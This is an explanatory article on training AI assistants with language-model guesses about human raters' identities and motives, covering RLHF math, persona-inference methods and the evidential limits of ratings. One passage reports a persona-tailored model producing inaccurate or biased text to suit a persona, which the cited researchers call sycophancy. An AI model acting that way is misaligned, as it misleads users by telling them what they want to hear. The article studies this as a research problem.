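# Risks of training AI on model-generated guesses about human raters

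## Human ratings and the guesses models make about them

Companies that build AI assistants train them on people's judgments of what the assistants write. These people are called raters, or annotators in many papers. A rater's record usually shows little more than which of two answers they preferred, so researchers have begun to use language models, the text-generating systems behind the assistants, to guess what sort of person the rater is and why they chose as they did. The resulting text is an inferred profile, which some papers call a persona or a value profile. Developers can train assistants partly on these guesses, by using the profiles to fit an assistant to individual tastes or to produce extra ratings without paying people for them.

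### From a choice to a training signal

The main method for learning from raters is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As Lambert (2025) describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data, which are records of a prompt, two or more responses and the response a rater chose, and use them to train a reward model to predict which response people would prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores from the reward model. Lambert now counts RLHF as one part of a larger process that also includes training on tasks whose answers a program can check. RLHF mostly contributes style and other preferences that are hard to quantify, so there is no answer key for checking a model's guesses about raters.

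*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) includes a real record from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. The record does not show whether this was because of its accuracy, which seems the obvious reason, or because it was longer or more cautious.

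Suppose a rater asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. One response is two lines long, and the other has twelve steps and warnings about bleach. The rater picks the two-line response.

Most reward models handle such a choice with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Each response gets a score, r, and the difference between two scores fixes the probability that a rater will prefer one to the other:

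P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose the reward model currently gives the two-line answer 1.2 and the twelve-step answer 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−0.8), or about a 69% chance that a rater picks the short answer. The training penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice, which is 0.37 if the rater picked the short answer and 1.17 if they picked the long one. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total penalty over thousands of comparisons. Liu and colleagues point out that only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to both answers would not change the prediction.

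Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on the recorded choices, a method called direct preference optimisation. This method uses the same preference data, which have the same gap.

### Why developers want to know who rated

The formula does not identify the rater. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that standard methods treat raters as interchangeable and their conflicting choices as noisy reports of one common truth. When raters want different things, fitting a single score resolves the conflict without anyone having decided how.

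The position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives an example in which 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like nuanced caveats. The Bradley-Terry score difference that best fits this split is the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, about 0.41, so the reward model represents the minority's size exactly. The minority's preference can still be lost in the last training step. In the idealised version of that step that Halpern and colleagues describe, the assistant's new probability of giving a response is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the response's score and β sets how hard training pushes toward high scores. An assistant that began by giving both kinds of answer equally often ends up giving direct answers 60% of the time with β at 1, 88% with β at 5, and 98% with β at 10.

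With more than two candidate responses, pooling behaves like a voting rule called the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues show that, given unlimited comparisons and an unrestricted reward model, the scores rank responses by how often a random rater would prefer each one to a random alternative. This favours answers that nearly everyone finds acceptable over answers that some people love and others dislike.

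Raters disagree often enough for this to matter. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual ratings behind two public datasets and found diverging preferences in about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of the contested pairs to find the causes, and a pair could have more than one. Length was a cause in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, while errors in the responses were a cause in 14% and 24%. People often differ over how long an answer they want, as in the wine-stain example. The study's reward models favoured one response in a contested pair about as strongly as when raters agreed, even after training on every individual rating.

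Some of the disagreement among raters is between social groups. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated responses to prompts about gender. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) ranked 28 models using comparisons by 23,404 participants. Age made the most difference to the rankings. A model's rank shifted by 2.8 places on average between age groups, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity.

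These averages are much less informative about any one rater. Ali and colleagues also measured agreement on toxicity within each group and got values between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Expertise shows the same pattern. In MultiPref, two crowd workers and two domain experts rated each pair. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, took the 2,885 pairs on which the crowd workers agreed with each other and the experts did too, and found that the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them. But across the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed with each other on half the pairs.

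Developers who want to look beyond average ratings often lack the data. According to Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, the major public preference datasets have either one rater per item or a single merged label, and developers of major models virtually stopped reporting raters' backgrounds after 2022. HelpSteer2 is a partial exception, since its creators later released the individual ratings. Even fewer datasets include raters' reasons. Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) write in *Whose Boat Does it Float?* that preference data "do not convey why" people prefer a response, so they have a language model supply the reason.

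### What a developer can know, and what a model can guess

Information about a rater comes from three sources. Raters can report traits such as age, gender and politics, usually in a questionnaire. Their earlier ratings are a second source. The third is a profile that a language model can infer, typically from those ratings.

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of information for predicting a person's ratings. One language model read some of the person's ratings and wrote a short profile of the values behind them. A second model then predicted ratings the first had not seen, using the profile, the person's demographics, the earlier ratings themselves, or no information about the person. On the four large datasets, the earlier ratings helped most. Profiles by the strongest model tested kept more than 70% of the usable information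 in those ratings. Demographics added little, except on a survey of American political opinions, where party affiliation predicted a great deal.

A serious argument for inferred profiles is that a paragraph a person can read and edit preserves most of what the raw record offers, and usually works better than the demographic categories developers might otherwise rely on. Two things limit this argument. The four large datasets cover opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgments, while PRISM, the only dataset on chat preferences, was too small for a confident result. And the model derives a profile from the ratings, so anything the profile adds to them comes from the model's general picture of what people are like.

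Inferred profiles contain two kinds of guess. An identity guess is about the rater's group, occupation, traits or values. A motive guess is about why the rater made a particular choice. Balepur and colleagues combine the two in one template, "The user is [attribute] and prefers [explanation of preference]". Suppose a model is given the wine-stain comparison and writes "busy professional who values efficiency". "Busy professional" is an identity guess. "Values efficiency" is both kinds of guess, because it describes a lasting trait of the rater and gives a reason for this one click.

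A model can be right about who a rater is and wrong about why they chose a response. The rater may be a busy professional, but may have rejected the long answer because step seven would have ruined the shirt, not because of its length. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, call the difficulty of working out why someone picked a response "preference attribution", and treat it as one of the main obstacles to personalised reward models.

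A model's guess about a rater's motive can also be unflattering, such as that the rater was tired, careless or biased, or had no view at all, and such a guess may be correct. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research to argue that people often answer questions on which they hold no stable opinion, especially questions about values. In their study, removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Deciding which ratings express a preference can therefore improve the training signal considerably or damage it just as much.

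### Five ways into training

The easiest place to put a guess about a rater is the prompt of an LLM judge, a language model that compares responses in place of a person. For example, a developer adds the guess "busy professional who values efficiency" and asks which of two answers about pension options this person would prefer. The judge picks the shorter one, and its verdict can enter the training data as though the rater had given it. Ryan and colleagues build such prompts from an inferred persona and some of the person's past choices. The prompts raised the judge's accuracy in predicting real users' choices by 4.4% on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare anonymous models.

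A reward model can also take the profile as part of its input, so that it scores a response for a particular kind of person. If the profile widens the gap between the scores of the two wine-stain answers from 0.8 to 1.6, the predicted chance of choosing the short one rises from 69% to 83%. The danger is that the model will also favor short answers on subjects where the rater would want detail. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model designed at Alibaba partly with this problem in mind. The model infers a new persona and scoring rubric for each situation, because someone may want brevity while driving and something more expressive in casual conversation.

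The third way to use these guesses is to put them in the assistant's own input. Each training example pairs a profile with the response that such a person supposedly prefers, and the assistant learns to fit its responses to the profile. The guesses then affect people who never rated anything. For example, a user who mentions a busy job may get two lines on a question that needed two pages. Balepur and colleagues trained a small model this way on personas from a much larger one. To limit stereotyping, they told the larger model to infer broad traits and avoid protected attributes such as race. Eight people then wrote 144 personas of their own and judged that the resulting model met the needs stated in them better than a model with ordinary preference training.

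A developer can also have a model invent the labels. The model is prompted to answer as a busy professional, for example, and rates thousands of pairs that no such person has seen. When the role consists of an age, race, gender or similar facts, the technique is called demographic prompting. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes a test of it on four language models, as groundwork for mixing their ratings with human ones. A model can also generate labels without being given a role. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) sampled ten judgments per pair from one model to estimate how much people would disagree. On prompts with several good answers, this raised the correlation between their reward model's predictions and human estimates of the split from 0.57 to 0.63. The full test set, including other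 prompts, had 150 pairs.

Much of the appeal of model-generated labels is their low cost. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) put the cost of a human preference example at about $1.30 and a synthetic one at one or two cents. At every budget where they trained on both, up to $1,000, synthetic data matched or beat human data. Their labelling model judged general quality rather than imitating a particular rater, and another language model scored the results. The finding supports using cheap labels, but the study did not test whether a model can stand in for a given person.

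Finally, a guess about a rater can affect whether a real rating is kept and how much it counts. Suppose the pipeline takes "busy" to mean "hurried" and concludes that the rater skimmed the twelve steps. It might halve the weight of the choice, so that a penalty of 0.37 counts as 0.19, or delete the record. The same profile that added votes for short answers when it was in the judge's prompt would here weaken or remove a real one. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or downweighting ratings that reflect no real preference, but they would identify them by repeating and rewording questions, which is a much better basis than one click. The filtering for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of reward models, uses language models and earlier reward models to discard preference pairs. Its developers acknowledge that some discarded pairs are sound and that their process may miss minority preferences.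 Neither filter needs a written profile, but a guess about motive, such as "careless", could easily be used in the same step.

Whichever route the guess takes, there are three objections to it. First, the model may stereotype the rater by relying on beliefs about a group, and so assume that a "busy professional" has tastes this person never showed. Second, the checking may be circular, because developers may use evidence that depends on the guess, for instance by asking the same model whether busy professionals like short answers. Third, repeated training may produce ratings that seem to confirm the guess, because an assistant that has learned to give this rater short answers leaves them little else to choose.

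## How models infer who raters are

All three objections depend on how a model arrives at its guess, and the published methods give it very different amounts of evidence. Balepur and colleagues use a single choice, Ryan and colleagues typically use five to fifteen choices per person, and Sorensen and colleagues use anywhere from two to several hundred ratings.

### A persona from one choice

Balepur and colleagues call the first half of their method persona inference. A language model reads five examples that the researchers wrote by hand, then a new comparison with one response labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". It then writes one sentence about the person who made the choice. The researchers instruct the model not to include specific details from the responses, because a persona such as "prefers the two-line answer" would only restate the choice. They then swap the labels and run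 the model again to get a persona for someone who would have preferred the other response.

Inferring a persona means imagining a plausible user. For the wine-stain question, the first run might produce "The user is busy and prefers quick fixes", and the second "The user is careful with clothes and prefers complete instructions". Only the first fits the rater's choice, and even that one may not describe the rater. One of the study's datasets consists of Reddit comments, where the "chosen" response is the one that got more upvotes, so there is no single rater for the persona to describe.

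Inferring who raters are can be useful. Most people who ask about taking brownies to a cake sale may like a direct answer, while a more practical person may prefer the answer the majority rejected because it also covers packaging. A model that learns only from the majority's choice isn't trained to serve the more practical person.

The researchers acknowledge that many personas can explain the same choice, so they have no true persona to compare with the model's. Instead, they had GPT-4o check whether each persona pointed to the intended response. It judged that 91% of the personas written by Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, did. Three doctoral students also read 80 personas and found them plausible. Many of the personas are about length. On BeaverTails, a dataset of questions that touch on possible harms, words such as "multiple" and "meticulous" are characteristic of personas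 for chosen responses, while "to-the-point" and "concise" are characteristic of those for rejected ones.

The second half of the method, persona tailoring, trains an assistant. Llama 3.1 405B wrote personas for three datasets, the largest with 2,449 training comparisons, and a model with eight billion parameters learned from the result. The small model first learned to imitate the chosen response when given the prompt and the persona. It then went through direct preference optimisation, which uses the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces the reward model's score with

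r = β ln(π(response | prompt, persona) / π₀(response | prompt, persona))

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, and β is a constant, which the researchers set to 0.1. Suppose training has tripled the probability of the two-line answer and halved that of the twelve-step one. The scores are then 0.11 and −0.07, and the formula gives a 54% chance that the rater prefers the two-line answer. The rater did choose it, so training continues to raise its probability relative to that of the twelve-step answer.

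The researchers trained only on the personas for chosen responses. A persona for a rejected response explains why someone might prefer it to one particular alternative, but the response may still be a poor answer for that person. When they included these personas in preference optimisation, the results were mostly worse than those of ordinary training.

The researchers measured the gains with Prometheus, a small open model trained to compare responses. On BeaverTails, it rated the tailored model as fitting the persona better than an ordinarily trained model in 72% of comparisons and worse in 10%. On a dataset of dialogues from Anthropic, the figures were 56% and 19%. The ordinary model never saw the persona in this test, so the tailored model was expected to win. In a fairer comparison, both models received the persona, and the tailored model still won on personalisation by 46% to 27%. Its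 lead was larger on personas for rejected responses, so the method seems to help most with less common needs. However, Prometheus is an imprecise judge. It agreed with two of the researchers on 62% of 50 comparisons, where guessing between win, loss and tie would give 33%.

Personalisation somewhat reduced judged quality. On BeaverTails, the tailored answers won on quality 37% of the time and lost 39%, but on Anthropic's dialogues they won 25% and lost 49%. The study's summary measure averages the margins on personalisation and quality, leaving out ties, and comes to +8.4 for those dialogues despite the loss on quality. The researchers attribute the loss to more specific answers appealing to fewer people, which is reasonable because Prometheus was not given the persona when it judged quality. The loss may not matter to a user whom the persona describes correctly, but a wrong persona gives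 the user an answer that suits someone else.

Some of the improvement evidently came from describing what the majority likes rather than from guessing about individuals. The researchers tested the tailored model with the same persona for every question in a dataset, based on the words most typical of chosen responses. It still beat ordinary training on the combined measure in two of three datasets. For BeaverTails, the persona was a meticulous user who wants an answer to cover several angles.

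Eight students tried the tailored model with their own personas. On BeaverTails questions, they found it clearly more personalised than the ordinary model and just as good at answering. On questions from Anthropic's dialogues, the gain in personalisation was small, and the answers addressed the question slightly less well. This is good evidence that a model trained on invented personas can adapt to real ones, but these students had described their own needs. When a model generates a rater's persona instead, the tailored model may follow that description just as closely even if it is wrong.

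Balepur and colleagues' model treated every persona as a legitimate need and would produce inaccurate, biased or irrelevant text to suit one. The researchers call this sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. They suggest training the model to decline undesirable personas, instructing it to ignore harmful requests, and flagging harmful personas before use. These measures could catch a persona that asks for misinformation, but they would let through "busy professional" whether or not it was true.

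### A persona from several choices

SynthesizeMe, a method by Ryan and colleagues, uses a person's own earlier choices to decide which guesses to keep. If the wine-stain rater has made ten choices, the method sorts them from earliest to latest. It uses the first five to form guesses, the next two to choose among the guesses, and the last three to test the result.

A language model reads one of the five early comparisons without seeing which response won. It generates reasoning about which response this user might prefer and why, then predicts the winner. If the prediction is wrong, the program discards the reasoning. The program repeats this on ten random subsets of the early choices and keeps whichever set of reasoning best helps the model predict the two choices that were set aside.

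Second, the model reads the surviving reasoning together with the choices and writes a persona in a single pass. An automatic search rewrote the instructions for this step to produce personas that predict choices well. Third, the model is given the persona and goes through the early comparisons again. The program selects the most useful examples by the same kind of trial, and the persona and examples become the prompt for an LLM judge.

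The test used 131 people from Chatbot Arena and 723 from PRISM. The researchers kept only people with at least five comparisons, and only questions on which reasonable people might disagree. They then discarded pairs on which five language models all agreed. These filters made the test deliberately hard, which helps explain why a judge with no information about the user scores little better than chance. The table gives the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly, with Llama models of two sizes.

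| Method | Arena, 8B | Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with no user information | 53.7 | 56.7 | 52.8 | 54.4 |
| Judge with demographics | – | – | 54.1 | 53.9 |
| Judge with running notes on the user | 58.1 | 57.6 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| Judge with persona | 57.4 | 53.7 | 53.7 | 53.8 |
| Judge with examples | 55.1 | 62.0 | 54.9 | 57.8 |
| Judge with persona and examples | 57.9 | 62.0 | 53.3 | 57.0 |
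| The same, with instructions tuned on the 70B model | 61.6 | – | 55.2 | – |
| Fine-tuned reward model | 68.3 | 71.5 | 64.3 | 63.5 |
| Fine-tuned reward model with persona | 67.3 | 72.2 | 63.1 | 64.0 |
| Fine-tuned reward model with persona and examples | 69.7 | 72.2 | 62.7 | 63.4 |

The 95% confidence intervals for the judges are about four points either way on Chatbot Arena and just over one point on PRISM. For the reward models, they are about five points either way on Chatbot Arena and just under two on PRISM.

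On both datasets, the 70B judge was slightly less accurate with the persona alone. The examples helped much more. With examples and no persona, the judge reached 62.0 on Chatbot Arena, 4.4 points above the best competing judge, which used running notes. The reported 3.4-point gain on PRISM also comes from the version with examples alone.

Personas look better with the smaller model. On Chatbot Arena, the 8B judge scored 53.7% without a persona, 57.4% with one, and 59.2% with one generated from the tuned instructions. The intervals still overlap because there were only 89 test users, so this result is encouraging but not conclusive. On PRISM, a 3B model scored 55.0% with demographics and at most 52.2% with anything SynthesizeMe supplied.

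One reason for the weak results may be that many of the personas are generic. When Ryan and colleagues grouped the Chatbot Arena personas by theme, the largest groups were about analytical depth, structured information, curiosity and accuracy. Most people would accept such a description of themselves, and it does little to predict which of two well-organised answers a rater would prefer. Only eight personas were in the group for humour, which would be a more distinctive taste. The personas did agree somewhat more often than chance with what PRISM participants had said they wanted from a language model.

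The bottom rows of the table matter most for training. The plain fine-tuned reward model gets no information about the individual and was trained only on thousands of other comparisons in the same dataset, yet it predicts the test users' choices far better than any judge with a persona. Adding personas or examples to the two larger reward models changed their accuracy by between −1.6 and +1.4 points, all within the confidence intervals. The paper therefore recommends SynthesizeMe mainly for prompting judges. On this evidence, a developer with plenty of preference data would gain nothing measurable by adding personas to the reward model.

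It may be unfair to judge the approach on people with so few choices. In tests with 2 to 15 choices per Chatbot Arena user, the 70B judge's accuracy rose by about 0.8 points with each extra choice, and five were enough to beat the judge without user information. SynthesizeMe also improved the judge in 12 of 14 tests on models from other developers, although only six of those tests included repeated runs, and the gain was statistically significant in three. The two exceptions were Google's Gemini 2.5 models on Chatbot Arena, where the larger model's accuracy fell from 68.1% to 66.4%. Ryan and colleagues suspect that Google had trained these models on the public Chatbot Arena data. Gemini 2.5 was also new at the time, and stronger judges may gain less from a persona.

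### Value profiles and the information they keep

Sorensen and colleagues measured how much information a written profile loses. They left the encoder, which writes the profile, untrained so that it would keep writing ordinary prose. The decoder, which predicts ratings from the profile, gives a probability for each rating the person might choose. The researchers trained the decoder on half of the raters and tested it on the other half, using ratings the encoder had not seen.

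Unlike SynthesizeMe's judge, the decoder is trained. An untrained judge has to rely on its own assumptions about what a "direct" or "sensitive" person would choose. The decoder was trained on how other raters with such profiles actually voted, so it can learn, for instance, that people whose profiles mention tolerance of profanity still object to slurs. That training probably helps explain why profiles did better here than personas did with the 70B judge.

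The measure of information starts from the decoder's penalty for each held-out rating, calculated in the same way as a reward model's. The usable information in a profile is the amount by which it lowers the average penalty:

usable information = average penalty without the profile − average penalty with it

The researchers trained a separate decoder for each kind of information to test each kind fairly. For example, a decoder with no information about the rater might give the correct rating a probability of 50%, for a penalty of 0.69. A decoder given a profile might raise the probability to 60%, for a penalty of 0.51, and one given the original ratings instead might raise it to 63%, for a penalty of 0.46. The profile then lowers the penalty by 0.18 and the ratings lower it by 0.23, so the profile keeps a little under 80% of the usable information in the ratings.

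The published figure of more than 70% is a ratio of this kind, a share of the information the earlier ratings give about the later ones. That information may be a small part of what there is to know about the person. In the invented example, a profile with a retention rate near 80% improves the prediction by only ten percentage points.

One of the four large datasets behind this figure, ValuePrism, has no human raters. Each of its "raters" is an abstract value, right or duty, and the "ratings" are judgments of actions from that point of view. A principle may well be easier for a language model to describe than a person. The other three datasets do contain people's ratings, and the profiles kept more than 70% there as well. The quality of the encoder also mattered, since profiles from Gemini 1.5 Pro improved predictions on all four datasets, while those from two smaller models made no significant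 difference on DICES, a dataset about toxicity.

Demographics outperformed the profiles only on OpinionQA, the survey of American political opinions. The decoder generally performed best when given both a profile and demographics, so each contained information the other lacked.

A further experiment suggests that many profiles do little more than sort people into types. The researchers took 100 profiles, picked the few that best predicted everybody's ratings, and assigned each rater to one of them. On DICES, two shared profiles kept 60% of the usable information, and eight did about as well as an individual profile for each rater. One of the two described someone with a high tolerance for offensive language, and the other someone sensitive to potential harm. Results on OpinionQA were similar, and the types followed political ideology even though the encoder had seen no demographics. Sorting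 worked less well for hate speech and for ValuePrism. Where it works, a developer can store each rater's type instead of a personal description.

Sorensen and colleagues also used the profiles to simulate a crowd. They drew 100 profiles for each item and had the decoder estimate how often two raters would agree about it. The estimates explained less than 20% of the variation in actual agreement. This is partly because the actual figures were noisy, with only about five raters per item, but the result still gives little support for generating ratings from invented populations. The researchers warn that value profiles are "inherently, guesses" and that several sets of values may fit the same ratings equally well.

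### Smaller models and newer methods

Using a very large model to write a persona for every rater is expensive. It would be cheaper if a small model could write the personas or do without them. *WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025) tested both possibilities with Zephyr, a model with seven billion parameters. Its "raters" were 50 famous people, from politicians such as Bernie Sanders to athletes. GPT-4 guessed which answers each would prefer, and human annotators agreed with its choices 78% of the time. The preferences in the study are therefore mostly a model's guesses about these people, not choices they made themselves.

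Zephyr was bad at inferring personas. The researchers compared its descriptions with reference profiles that GPT-4 wrote knowing the person's name. The word overlap was 0.23 for the right person and 0.22 for someone picked at random, so Zephyr's personas contained almost nothing specific to the person. GPT-4 did somewhat better with the same kind of evidence, scoring 0.29 and 0.26.

Zephyr was not much better at using a persona. When it used one written by GPT-4, its answers lost to those it gave without a persona in 55% of comparisons. After training on other people's preferences with personas attached, Zephyr learned to use personas, even for people who were not in the training data. It then beat the original Zephyr without a persona 64% of the time, but lost this advantage when the researchers removed the persona. A small model therefore seems to need both an explicit persona from a stronger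 model and training in how to use it.

Tang and colleagues also found that, as a side effect, the trained model's scores on general tests of safety, reasoning and factual accuracy varied by up to 10% depending on whose persona was in its input. Performance mostly returned to normal without a persona, so they suggest leaving it out when a question has an objective answer. If an assistant trained on guesses about raters behaves the same way, a mistaken persona could affect its safety, reasoning and accuracy as well as its style.

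Since then, several groups have tried to avoid a single fixed description. Zhang and colleagues compared P-GenRM's situation-specific personas with SynthesizeMe's fixed ones, using several models as judges, and P-GenRM's consistently did better. But the plain fine-tuned reward model remained a strong competitor. Two versions of it in the same study scored 67% and 71% on Chatbot Arena and about 63% on PRISM, close to the scores Ryan and colleagues had found.

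*EpiPersona* (2026) treats the persona as a hidden variable. Its model infers a probability distribution over possible personas from a person's comparisons, then scores each response using both the persona and the current conversation. In principle, this can represent uncertainty about the rater. After one click on a two-line answer, the model could assign some probability to each of "busy", "dislikes bleach" and "knows about laundry already", whereas a written persona usually includes only one of them. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) also infers preferences from a set of a person's comparisons, without writing a description. These methods avoid putting a stereotype into words, but they also give the rater no description to read or correct.

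Researchers now routinely use written personas to fill gaps in data. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models that take a user profile as input, but the Chatbot Arena data available for training them had no profiles. The researchers had a language model summarise each user's history into a short persona covering stable preferences, interests and style. They used these personas in the training data in place of user information that nobody had collected.

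### What a profile adds to past ratings

The simplest alternative to a profile is to give the model the person's past ratings and let it draw conclusions from them. Sorensen and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison, because they took the profiles and the raw examples from the same ratings and trained a separate decoder for each format. They found that writing a profile loses up to 30% of the usable information.

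In SynthesizeMe, the effect of adding a persona to the examples depended on the size of the judge model. With the 70B model, the persona did not change accuracy on Chatbot Arena and lowered it by 0.8 points on PRISM. With the 8B model, the tuned persona raised accuracy from 55.1% to 61.6% on Chatbot Arena, but by only 0.3 points on PRISM. Perhaps a large model can detect from the examples alone that a user keeps choosing short answers, while a small one benefits from an explicit description. However, most of the examples included the judge's own reasoning about why the user chose as they did, so even the version without a persona contained guesses about motives. Ryan and colleagues did not test the same choices without that reasoning.

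Unlike Sorensen, Tang and colleagues found that personas worked better than past answers as input for their trained model. The comparison gave personas an advantage, because Zephyr wrote them from four past answers, while the alternative supplied only two and left out the rejected responses, which show what a person was choosing against. Model size alone cannot explain why the two studies differ, since the decoder that did best with raw ratings in Sorensen's study had nine billion parameters, only slightly more than Zephyr.

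Balepur and colleagues treat each comparison separately and have no rating history to compare the personas with. They report gains over training without personas, so their results do not show whether a persona is more useful to a developer than a second rating from the same person.

Most of these results measure how well a model predicts someone's choices, which only indirectly indicates how well it will write for them. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* reports that accuracy at ranking responses is a very poor basis for choosing a personalised reward model to steer an assistant's answers as it writes them. A persona could therefore help the user even if it adds no accuracy, and a gain of a point or two may make no difference to them.

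The better case for profiles is practical. They are shorter than the records they summarize. GPT-4's personas in the study by Tang and colleagues averaged 209 words, while two past answers took up 536, and the full record of a rater with hundreds of ratings would be many times too long for a prompt. Profiles can also be used with different models. For example, prompts that SynthesizeMe built with a 3B model improved GPT-4o-mini's predictions. Most importantly, a rater can correct a profile but could hardly correct a record of four hundred clicks. However, Sorensen and colleagues leave for future work whether people feel that the profiles represent them.

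## Why ratings do not settle who the rater is or why they chose

So far, the main measure of a profile has been how well it predicts a rater's choices. Developers who train on profiles often also assume that the profile describes the rater accurately and that this description explains the choices. Ratings are much weaker evidence for either assumption than for a profile's predictive accuracy.

### Four standards for a profile

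A profile of a rater is plausible if such a person could exist and have made the choice. It is predictive if it helps a model guess the rater's later choices. It is true if it describes the actual person, and it is correct about the cause if it gives the actual reason for their choice. Meeting one of these standards does not guarantee meeting the next.

Balepur and colleagues give an example of a choice that fits several plausible profiles of the person who made it. A user asks what to eat tonight, and the two responses are "Pizza!" and "Go eat steak". Someone might prefer the first because they want a vegetarian option, because they like enthusiasm or because they like brevity. Suppose the same person then chooses between a long, excited recipe for lentil curry and the single word "Steak". Someone who wants a vegetarian option or likes enthusiasm would probably choose the curry, while someone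 who likes brevity would choose "Steak". At least one of the three profiles must therefore predict the second choice badly.

Language models are good at writing plausible rater profiles to explain either choice. When Llama 3.1 405B wrote personas for Balepur and colleagues, those for rejected responses pointed to the intended response only six percentage points less often than those for chosen ones. GPT-4o judged the two kinds of persona to be of similar quality on three of the four datasets. This suited the researchers, who were looking for needs that the majority overlooks. But if a model can explain either choice about equally well, we should have little confidence in its explanation of the choice the rater actually made.

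A profile can predict a person's ratings without describing that person accurately. Sorensen and colleagues had the raters in two datasets share eight profiles and lost little accuracy, even though the model had written nearly every rater's profile about someone else. One of the profiles for DICES, the toxicity dataset, describes a person who reacts strongly to overt negativity. It might predict a professional moderator's ratings very well, even if the moderator is hard to offend and is only applying the rules of the job.

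Sorensen and colleagues showed that the predictions follow from what the profiles mean. They gave Gemini two contrasting profiles and two sets of predictions, and it matched them correctly 80% of the time on PRISM and up to 96% on the other datasets. This is useful if a rater wants to change the predictions by editing the profile, but the test doesn't show whether the profile fits the person.

Even a true profile of a rater can give the wrong reason for a choice. For example, a busy professional might reject a long answer only because its seventh step would ruin a shirt, and not because of its length.

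The rater may not know the reason either. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare AI responses and explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. Participants failed to notice 91% of these 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

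Wu's experiment shows that a person can give a convincing reason for a choice they did not make, so a convincing reason from a language model is also weak evidence of why a rater chose. The experiment doesn't show that people never know why they chose. Some participants who missed a swap still gave reasons that fitted their original choice, and others wrote something too vague to fit either response.

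### What six similar choices reveal

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a choice can reveal about a rater:

P(type of rater | choice) = P(type of rater) × P(choice | type of rater) / P(choice)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities to four explanations for why the rater picked the two-line answer about the wine stain. The rater may be a busy expert, a novice who wants something simple, or someone reading in a second language. Or they may have had no particular reason and been equally likely to pick either answer. The table gives invented starting probabilities and the results of applying the rule after one, six and twenty independent choices of the short answer.

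| Possible rater | Starting probability | Chance of picking the short answer | After 1 choice | After 6 choices | After 20 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy expert | 10% | 0.8 | 13% | 31% | 47% |
| Novice | 20% | 0.7 | 23% | 28% | 6% |
| Second-language reader | 10% | 0.8 | 13% | 31% | 47% |
| No particular reason | 60% | 0.5 | 50% | 11% | under 0.1% |

The overall chance of a short choice is initially 0.6, so the probability that the rater is an expert after one such choice is 0.1 × 0.8 / 0.6, or 13%. The most likely explanation is still that the rater had no particular reason. Balepur and colleagues' template requires an attribute and an explanation of the preference, so a model can't give that answer. The best it could do is write "novice", which would be wrong 77% of the time.

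Six choices nearly rule out the possibility that the rater has no leaning either way, and they raise the predicted chance that the next choice will also be short from 60% to 74%. That is real progress for a developer who only wants to predict the length of answer this person likes.

The choices don't distinguish the expert from the second-language reader. Each short choice multiplies both probabilities by 0.8, and each long choice would multiply both by 0.2, so their ratio never changes. With more such data, each probability approaches 50%. Testing on held-out ratings can't distinguish them either, because "busy expert" and "second-language reader" lead to the same predictions. The difference matters only when an assistant uses the profile for something other than predicting these choices. If it writes for an expert, it may use technical terms that a second-language reader would find harder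 to follow.

When two explanations predict the ratings equally well, which one a model favors depends on the probabilities it started with. A model that starts by assuming experts are four times as common as second-language readers will still consider the expert four times as likely after seeing the rater choose the shorter answer a thousand times. A language model's assumptions about people come largely from its training text, and this kind of data would never correct them.

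One comparison of a different kind can do more to tell these explanations apart than any number of wine-stain questions. Suppose that, after the six choices, the rater sees a short answer full of technical terms and a longer one in plain words. An expert picks the technical answer with probability 0.8, a novice with probability 0.3 and a second-language reader with probability 0.2, while someone with no particular reason picks it half the time. If the rater picks the technical answer, the probability that they are an expert rises to 55%, and the probability that they are a second-language reader falls to 14%.

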